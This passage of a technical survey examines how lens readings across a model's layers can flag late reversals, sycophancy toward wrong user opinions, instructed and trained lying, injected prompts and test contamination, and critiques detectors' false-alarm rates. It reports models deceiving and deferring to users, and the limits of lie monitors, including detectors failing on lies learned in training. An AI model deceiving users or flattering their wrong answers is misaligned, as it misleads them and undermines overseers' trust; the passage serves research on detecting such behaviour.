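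A reversal can be a genuine correction, in which late layers add something the middle layers lacked, as when "oreceptor" gave way to "oregressive". An intermediate step, such as "Mars" on the way to "red", can also look like a dropped answer. These changes also appear when nobody pressures the model, and switching off the late layers makes the answers worse.

A **lens artefact** is a change in the lens's reading without a matching change in the model's prediction. The logit lens's bias can cause one, and so can normalising twice. In the first version of his paper, Rana's code mistakenly normalised twice at the last layer, where his main effect occurs. He later reran all the experiments with corrected code, and now checks that the last reading matches the model's real output for every prompt.

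The most useful single test is to compare the same question with and without pressure, because corrections and artefacts usually appear in both versions. In Rana's data, the forbidden word rose almost identically without the instruction on prompts where the model later obeyed and on those where it didn't, so neither the question nor the lens can explain why the two groups separated with the instruction.

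The comparison isn't conclusive, since extra text can also disrupt a model's processing or make a question harder, so showing suppression still requires an intervention. Halawi and colleagues set the outputs of heads to zero, which can put the network into a state it never normally reaches. They suggest replacing the outputs with their average values instead.

### Instructed lies and a model's own deception

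In most experiments on lying, researchers tell the model to lie. Pandey told the model that it was a dishonest assistant and gave it the false answer to assert. In seven models, the top heads for this task and for deference overlapped by 25% to 74%, more than chance would predict. His lens series covered only deference, so it doesn't show whether late reversals occur in lying.

Even if instructed lies showed reversals, the result might not carry over to a model that deceives on its own initiative. An instructed model follows a command and often only has to copy a false answer from the prompt, much as GPT-J copied false labels. A model with its own reason to deceive would have to choose to do so and invent something plausible. It could make that choice many tokens before the answer, and the false answer might then rank first from the middle layers onwards without ever having to overtake the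 true one.

A reading taken only at the answer could miss a reversal that happened between tokens instead of between layers. This is more likely when a model writes out its reasoning, because Feng and colleagues found that a model's preference for the user's answer shifts as it reasons and isn't fixed when it reads the prompt.

Nyoma came closer to unprompted deception with a bluffing game, in which he still told the model to make the user believe something false but let it choose the lie. Qwen2.5-7B invented a lie for 24 of 35 facts and Phi-3-mini for 11. Nyoma detected the lies with a property of the hidden states, not with a lens. When he applied only social pressure, a Qwen model gave in on one of 27 facts it knew, which was too few to study. He lists deception that arises from a model's own learned objectives as untested.

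## Which measure best flags a late reversal?

The answer log-odds is the best flag for a late reversal, because its sign changes when the less probable of two answers becomes the more probable one. No distance can match this, because a distance gives the size of a change but not its direction. But to use the log-odds, someone has to name the two answers in advance.

### Three test steps

Suppose a question has one true and one false answer. Each prediction below lists the probabilities of the true answer, the false answer and all other tokens combined.

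- Sharpening goes from (0.40, 0.10, 0.50) to (0.80, 0.05, 0.15). The true answer extends its lead.
- Reversal goes from (0.50, 0.30, 0.20) to (0.30, 0.50, 0.20). The false answer overtakes the true one.
- Quiet suppression goes from (0.05, 0.90, 0.05) to (0.001, 0.949, 0.05). The false answer already leads, and the true one almost disappears.

The "other" probability is spread over many tokens, each less likely than the leading answer, so the true answer is the top token both before and after the sharpening. If the probabilities of those tokens all shrink by the same factor, combining them into one token changes only the logit distance, which the table calculates for the combined token.

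| Measure | Sharpening | Reversal | Quiet suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.400 | 0.200 | 0.049 |
| Hellinger | 0.300 | 0.159 | 0.137 |
| Fisher-Rao | 0.854 | 0.452 | 0.388 |
| JSD | 0.088 | 0.025 | 0.016 |
| KL(before‖after) | 0.394 | 0.102 | 0.148 |
| KL(after‖before) | 0.339 | 0.102 | 0.046 |
| Logit distance | 1.39 | 0.72 | 3.22 |
| Top token changed? | no | yes | no |
| Answer log-odds before | 1.39 | 0.51 | −2.89 |
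| Answer log-odds after | 2.77 | −0.51 | −6.86 |

Every distance is 1.9 to 3.9 times as large for the harmless sharpening as for the reversal, so any threshold low enough to catch the reversal also flags the sharpening. Only the quiet suppression's rank among the three steps depends on the distance used. It ranks first by logit distance, second by KL(before‖after), and last by the rest.

Reversing the step, from (0.30, 0.50, 0.20) to (0.50, 0.30, 0.20), corrects a mistake, yet every distance gives it the same value as the reversal. KL divergence is equal in both directions here because the step only swaps two probabilities. Comparing top tokens doesn't distinguish the two steps either, since the top token changes in both. Only the log-odds do, falling from 0.51 to −0.51 in the reversal and rising by the same amount in the correction.

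The top token does not change in the quiet suppression, so it cannot flag it. This may be acceptable for a monitor, because a model that always picks its most likely token would give the same false answer before and after the step. It matters more to a researcher who wants to know whether the true answer is still available. The log-odds fall by 3.97, almost four times as much as in the reversal, although far less probability moves. An alarm based only on the size of the fall would therefore react most strongly to tiny probabilities, where rounding and lens errors are largest. Checking for a change of sign first, and then the size of the fall, is safer.

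### The same failure in vision-language models

An experiment with images shows that this problem also occurs in real models. In *MLLMs Get It Right, Then Get It Wrong*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave five vision-language models an image and a text that contradicted it, such as a picture of a red car with a claim that the car is blue. They kept only questions that a model had answered correctly in all five trials when the text matched the image, so a failure was unlikely to come from an inability to recognize what was in the image.

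For each answer, the researchers found the pair of neighbouring layers with the largest JSD, ignoring the early layers. In LLaVA-1.6-7B, this jump came at similar depths whether the model answered correctly or repeated the false text. They then averaged the log-odds of the image's answer against the text's answer before and after the jump. The average fell in 85% of the cases where the model repeated the false text. Among correct answers, it rose or held steady in 89% of cases where the text contradicted the image and 91% where the text was consistent with it.

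As in the letter-count study, sorting the answers by outcome guarantees part of this result, because the log-odds must end below zero in every failure. The result is more useful for describing how known failures unfold than for predicting new ones.

Even taken at face value, it would be a poor detector of failures as rare as those in the earlier monitoring example (100 in 10,000). It would catch 85 of the 100 failures but also raise about 900 to 1,100 false alarms.

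*CRAFT* (2026), a study of medical vision-language models, used the tuned lens to track the gap between the logits of the wrong and right answers. In the control cases, which had no conflict, the right answer led at every layer. When there was a conflict, the wrong answer took the lead between layers 18 and 25, and removing the attention heads that the researchers held responsible prevented this. The reversal is fairly convincing because the tuned lens tends to hide answers that the model drops.

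### What it costs to name the answers

A monitor with access to the true answer could check the model's output against it without using the log-odds. The log-odds add evidence about whether the model favoured the true answer at any layer. This is valuable in research, where the questions come with answers, but less so in ordinary use.

The method does not always require knowing which answer is true. For a yes-or-no question, or one where the user has proposed an answer, the candidates are clear from the prompt, and a change in the sign of their logit gap is visible whichever is correct. *Trajectory-Guided Steering* (2026), which classifies clinical documents, compares the logit gap between two answer tokens at the layer where the model first seems to commit to one of them with the gap at the last layer. Using only these two readings avoids the noisy early layers.

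When only one answer is available, researchers can compare it with its strongest competitor. *Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses the *truth margin*, which is the logit of the reference answer minus the highest logit of any other token. The margin is positive exactly when the reference answer is the top token, so a change of sign shows whether the top token changed to or from the reference answer. But the strongest competitor can change from layer to layer, so a falling margin doesn't show which answer is gaining.

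Even with the right candidates, an ordinary answer can look like a reversal. In *Lightweight Hallucination Detection via Semantic Token-Group Logit Trajectories*, Lee and Yoshinaga asked six models whether statements were true and tracked words such as "True" and "False" through the layers. The affirmative words tended to rise earlier whatever the final answer was. A model that correctly answers "False" may therefore seem to switch from "True" to "False". This bias would show up if each question were asked in two forms, one with the correct answer "True" and one with the correct answer "False".

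Lee and Yoshinaga combine different spellings of an answer by averaging the logits of "True", "TRUE", "true" and the versions with a leading space. This gives every spelling equal weight, so a change in one the model would almost never write can move the average. Adding up the probabilities of each answer's spellings and taking the log-odds of the totals avoids this.

### Following whatever token was ahead

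Li, Cheng and colleagues also propose a signal that needs no named answers. They take the top token just before the largest JSD step and multiply its probability there by the share of that probability it has lost by the last layer. The product simplifies to

loss = p_ℓ(a) − p_L(a), or 0 if a gained probability

where a is the top token at layer ℓ. It is simply the amount of probability that the earlier favourite loses, and it can never exceed the total variation between the two predictions. If the three test steps each run from layer ℓ to the last layer, the loss is 0 for the sharpening, 0.20 for the reversal and 0 for the quiet suppression. It therefore avoids the main mistake of the distances.

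The researchers used this signal to decide how strongly to blend the earlier logits into the final ones. The blending raised accuracy on tests with contradictory texts by up to 9.4 percentage points, which shows that restoring the earlier favourite often helped on questions designed to mislead.

The loss still doesn't distinguish good changes from bad ones. In the backwards reversal, which corrects a mistake, the false answer loses 0.20 and the signal has the same value, so ordinary late corrections would trigger it too. Choosing layer ℓ by the largest JSD step can also miss a reversal if a larger sharpening step occurs elsewhere in the trajectory. Checking the favourite at every middle layer would remove that problem, but lens noise would then have more chances to trigger the signal.

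### Comparing the direction of successive steps

Another approach is to keep the whole change in the prediction as a vector and to check whether it points the same way as the previous one. Li, You and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Decoder Layer Skipping*, calculate the cosine

c_ℓ = (Δ_ℓ · Δ_ℓ−1) / (|Δ_ℓ| · |Δ_ℓ−1|), with Δ_ℓ = p_ℓ − p_ℓ−1

The value is 1 if two successive changes point the same way and −1 if they point in opposite directions. It can be computed without specifying an answer. The DeLask method treats a value below −0.15 as a sign that a layer is introducing an error, and mixes that layer's hidden state with the previous layer's.

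The reversal and the quiet suppression move probability in the same direction, from the true answer to the false one. If the previous layer had moved probability to the true answer in equal amounts from the other two entries, the cosine would be −0.87 for both, compared with 0.92 for the sharpening. The cosine therefore detects the quiet suppression, which a comparison of top tokens misses.

The cosine ignores the size of a change, so it can flag the wrong layer. Suppose the probability of the true answer goes from 0.50 to 0.90, then 0.89, then 0.20 across successive layers, and a single rival answer has the rest. With only two answers, a change can point in only two directions, so the cosine is −1 for the dip of 0.01 and +1 for the collapse that follows, because the collapse continues in the direction of the dip. DeLask would correct the harmless layer and not the harmful one. If the probability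 had stayed at exactly 0.90 instead of dipping, the cosine would be undefined at both layers.

On LLaMA3-8B, DeLask raised accuracy on one version of TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, from 39.72% to 41.74%. TruthfulQA has 817 questions, so this gain is about 17 more correct answers. The researchers also compared their thresholds on this test. The gains were smaller on the exam questions of MMLU (65.25% to 65.43%) and on school mathematics (54.89% to 55.42%).

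The results also give little evidence of how informative the cosine's size is. DeLask keeps a share σ(β·c) of the suspect layer's state, where σ is the logistic function and c is the cosine, and it worked best with β = 0.01. At that setting the share is between 0.497 and 0.500 for every flagged layer, so the method mixes in about half of the previous state whether the cosine is −0.2 or −1.

DeLask never alters the last two layers. Li, You and colleagues had found that the model tended to do better without layers that had negative cosines. The final layer was an exception, because the unembedding matrix relies on it and removing it disrupts the output. In Rana's work, the forbidden words lost most of their probability in those last two layers, so DeLask couldn't have prevented that kind of reversal.

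Jung and Jung (2026), in *Tracing Logit Trajectories Across Layer Depth*, represent each layer's change in the logits as a vector and combine these vectors over a whole dataset. They summarise how consistent the changes are and how much their direction rotates. Across six languages and five language tasks, they found regular patterns that single-number divergences often obscure.

This supports keeping direction, but it concerns datasets rather than individual answers. Averaging over a dataset can hide reversals. If the prediction changes from "Paris" to "Lyon" on one question and from "red" to "blue" on another, the two vectors have little in common. Changes in opposite directions cancel out. Reversals add up only when the questions share their answer tokens, such as "True" and "False". Logit vectors also give every unlikely token as much weight as the leading ones.

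Weighting each token by its final probability, as Belrose and colleagues did when they compared the effects of edits, would reduce that last problem. But an answer that ends at a probability of 0.001 would then have almost no weight, so it would be better to weight each token by the average of its probabilities before and after the step.

### A sycophancy study with two different turning points

In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang and colleagues applied a directional measure and a distance to the same lens readings, and the two pointed to different layers. They gave seven models multiple-choice exam questions from MMLU, once on their own and once after a wrong opinion from the user, such as "I believe the right answer is B". The models agreed with the wrong opinion 63.7% of the time on average, ranging from 46.6% to 95.1%. The rate was almost the same whether the user claimed to be a beginner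 or an expert.

To follow the models' preferences, the researchers read the logits of the four option letters at each layer and rescaled them:

DS(x) = (z_x − z_min) / (z_max − z_min)

This *decision score* is 1 for the leading option and 0 for the last. In Llama 3.1 8B, neither the correct answer nor the user's answer had a clear advantage in the first ten layers, whether or not the prompt contained an opinion. The scores with and without an opinion diverged between layers 16 and 19, and from about layer 19 the user's answer dominated when the prompt contained an opinion.

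When the opinion was present, the correct answer never gained a strong lead. Despite the paper's title, the decision score therefore suggests that the opinion prevented a preference from forming rather than overrode one. This fits the late-forming preferences that Feng and colleagues found.

Wang and colleagues measure the KL divergence between the model's predictions for the plain prompt and the opinion prompt at the same layer. They report that this divergence peaked around layer 23, four layers after the shift in the decision score, and infer a two-stage process in which the model's preference changes first and its internal representation follows. But the divergence compares two prompts rather than two layers, so a high value at layer 23 doesn't mean that layer 23 changed either prediction much, since the difference may have built up in earlier layers.

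A single change could produce the same delay. The decision score uses only the four letters, while KL divergence covers the whole vocabulary. Suppose that at layer 19 the letters hold 1% of the probability. With the plain prompt, the correct letter has a probability of 0.006 and the user's letter has 0.002. With the opinion prompt, these two values are swapped and all others stay the same. The KL divergence between the two distributions is then 0.004. If later layers move all the probability to the letters and keep the same ratios, the divergence rises to 0.44, which is 100 times as large, even though the preference between the answers hasn't changed. Calculating the KL divergence over the four letters alone would show whether a second stage exists.

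The decision score can be the same for a near tie and a large lead, so it can turn noise in the early layers into apparent preferences. Logits of 10, 9.9, 9.8 and 9.8 give scores of 1, 0.5, 0 and 0, and so do logits of 10, 0, −10 and −10, even though the log-odds between the first two options are 0.1 in the first case and 10 in the second.

The position of the peak is also uncertain. For their next experiment, Wang and colleagues chose the layer with the highest KL divergence, which they give there as layer 32. Copying the hidden state at that layer from the plain run into the opinion run reduced agreement with the user by 36%, and copying in the other direction raised agreement to 47%. They conclude that late layers cause the deference.

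But layer 32 is the last in Llama 3.1 8B, so copying its state at the position where the model answers transfers the other run's answer. The experiment confirms that the two runs end differently, but it doesn't show where the difference arose. Copying the states around layer 19 would better test the earlier turning point.

In another comparison, the KL divergence did track how strongly an opinion in the prompt influenced the prediction, although it can't show which answer gained. Opinions in the first person ("I believe") produced 13.6% more agreement on average than opinions in the third person ("they believe"), and in Llama they also produced a higher divergence from the plain prompt in the last layers.

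### When has a prediction settled?

Some studies look for the layer at which a prediction reaches its final form. The layer they identify depends on how they treat a prediction that comes close to its final form and then moves away again.

To identify deep-thinking tokens, Chen and colleagues apply their threshold to a running minimum, the lowest JSD from the final prediction so far. This minimum can never rise, so the rule picks the first layer that comes close enough to the final prediction, and later layers have no effect. They introduce the minimum "to enforce a strict notion of settling", but it makes the test less strict.

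Yauw, Kou and Yang (2026), in *Integrated and Cross-Architecture Interpretation of LLM Reasoning*, require the JSD to fall below the threshold and stay there at every later layer. Prediction depth is defined with the same condition on top tokens.

An example with two answers shows how much the two rules can differ. The table gives the probability of the true answer and the JSD from the final prediction.

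| Reading | True answer | JSD from the final prediction (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.71 |
| 4 (final) | 0.05 | 0 |

With a threshold of 0.5 bits, the running minimum puts the settling point at the first reading, although the model then favours the opposite answer until the end. The stricter rule puts it at the fourth reading. On a full vocabulary, the two rules should give different settling points less often, because early predictions are usually far from the final one.

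Yauw and colleagues describe their measure as the one from Chen and colleagues, but their rule is stricter, so the two shares of deep-thinking tokens aren't comparable. The stricter rule can never put the settling point earlier, so it labels at least as many tokens as deep. This may be part of why Yauw and colleagues find that the measure marks too many tokens to be useful alone. Their main result is that between 63% and 94% of the tokens carrying most information about the right answer were deep, but if most tokens are deep anyway, chance alone would produce a large overlap.

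With the stricter rule, however, a single noisy reading near the end can move the settling point from layer 10 to layer 35. Running both rules is more informative, because a gap between their results means that the prediction approached its final form, left it and returned.

Like prediction depth, however, neither rule shows which answer the middle layers favoured, so neither can identify a late reversal.

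### Detecting injected prompts

In their test on injected prompts, Belrose and colleagues gave the whole trajectory to outlier detectors instead of choosing a single measure. The table compares the AUROCs of these detectors on Pythia 12B with those of a simpler method that uses the middle layer's hidden state. For each lens, it shows the better result from two outlier detectors.

| Task | Tuned lens | Logit lens | Middle hidden state |
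|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| MC TACO | 0.74 | 0.68 | 1.00 |
| SciQ | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Five other tasks | 1.00 | 0.78 to 1.00 | 1.00 |

Belrose and colleagues say that detection is nearly perfect where the attack drives accuracy well below chance. But the attack's success only partly explains how well detection works. On MC TACO, the attack cut the model's F1 score from 0.40 to 0.06, yet the trajectories were much worse than the hidden state at detecting it.

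The experiment doesn't show that either method recognises an attack. The injected prompts contain an extra sentence that the normal ones lack, and a harmless extra sentence might look just as unusual. Adding a harmless sentence to some of the normal test prompts would settle this.

### Newer detectors of lies

A more recent detector is designed to detect lying itself. In *Representations in Motion*, Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026) used hidden states from every layer of Llama-3.1-8B, instead of lens readings, to find the direction that separates true statements from false ones. They did this first with the model instructed to be honest and then with it instructed to lie. The two directions were roughly parallel in the early layers, began to diverge at around layer 9, and were almost opposite in the late layers.

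The researchers then reduced each answer's path to three numbers per layer and trained a classifier to distinguish honest answers, successful lies and failed lies. It was right 90% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing, and 77% of the time with instructions it had not seen. They also tried role-play without an order to lie, for example as a salesperson who earns commission. A classifier trained on ordered lies was right 68% of the time on role-play, and one trained on role-play was right 76% of the time on ordered lies.

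One of the three numbers measures the difference between hidden states under honest and lying instructions. Failed lies and successful ones score similarly on this measure, so part of the classifier's accuracy comes from recognising the instruction to lie rather than the lie itself. The two directions also rotated apart when the model honestly described a scene from another person's viewpoint, so an alarm based on rotation alone would flag honest answers. Yang and colleagues report accuracy but not a false-alarm rate, which makes it hard to judge how well the classifier would work as a monitor.

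The rotation starts early, which matters when looking only at the last layers. In *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025), researchers switched off parts of Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, and concluded that instructed lying happens mainly at layers 13 to 23. Comparing only the last few layers could miss most of that process.

*When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) argues the opposite, that later layers must turn a preserved truth into a lie. Its evidence is that a simple classifier can predict the model's "True" or "False" from the middle layers, under honest and deceptive instructions alike. But a lie about a true-or-false statement is the opposite of the truth, so a classifier trained on deceptive runs could predict the output equally well whether the middle layers represent the truth or a lie that the model has already prepared.

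### Does the shape of the trajectory help?

For a related task, predicting whether a statement is true, the path across layers adds little. In *HalluTracer*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a separate classifier at every layer of six models and tested several ways of combining the scores. A plain average over layers did better than one selected layer. Learning the best weight for each layer changed the AUROC by at most 0.72 points on a scale of 100.

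Those weights could have been positive for middle layers and negative for late ones, a pattern that would pick up a late fall. The small gain suggests that such falls carried little extra information in these tests. But most of the tests used statements from datasets, with nothing to push the models to drop a true answer. Trajectories might help more on questions where users pressure the model.

Lee and Yoshinaga's results are similar. Their classifier used the logits of six groups of words, such as "True" and "No", from successive layers. On Llama 3.1 8B it judged 90.69% of statements correctly, compared with 90.47% for a classifier that used all 4,096 numbers of one hidden state. The trajectory of the logits is therefore a very compact summary. But the model's own answers were right 89.98% of the time, so tracking the logits through the layers improved accuracy by less than one percentage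 point.

### Why false-alarm rates matter

A detector with a high AUROC can still miss most cases when false alarms have to be rare. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested classifiers on records of AI agents working under pressure. It replayed actions by Gemini through another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and examined that model's hidden states at layer 27. The classifier for falsified information had an AUROC of 0.979, but it caught 56.8% of cases at a 2% false-alarm rate and only 18.9% at a 1% rate.

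Those false-alarm rates apply to single turns, and an agent may take many turns to finish a task. If false alarms were independent, a rate of 2% per turn would mean that 64% of honest 50-turn tasks had at least one false alarm.

Few trajectory detectors come with comparable figures. One exception is *LogitTrace* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), which detects contamination, meaning that a model saw test questions during training. It follows the probabilities of the ten digits through the layers as a model begins to answer a mathematics problem. On Llama-3.1-8B, it caught 95.7% of contaminated problems with a false-alarm rate of 12.8%. When He, Zhao and colleagues rephrased the problems, the detection rate fell to 63.0% and the false-alarm rate to 4.1%.

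Using the ten digits avoids naming the answer, but it works only for numerical questions. The contaminated and clean problems came largely from different collections, so the detector may partly have learned to tell the collections apart. To check this, the researchers trained a model on problems that the detector had almost always called clean. The share that the detector flagged rose from 2.2% to up to 45.1%, which suggests that it detects memorisation but misses much of it.

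Published false-alarm rates also need checking. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) repeated a well-known study whose classifier had caught at least 96% of lies with 1% false alarms. After they corrected an error in the code that set the threshold, the classifier caught 73.2%.

They then compared detectors on prompted lies and on lies learned in training. To produce the trained lies, they trained 13 models to hide something, such as a belief about the user's gender, and confirmed from the models' written reasoning that the models held the beliefs they denied. Detectors based on hidden states or output probabilities had a median balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on lies and on honest answers, which is 0.50 for guessing) of 0.81 to 0.85 on prompted lies, but only 0.50 to 0.65 on trained ones. A language model that read the written reasoning reached 0.82 on the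 trained lies, partly because the researchers had used the same reasoning to confirm the hidden beliefs.
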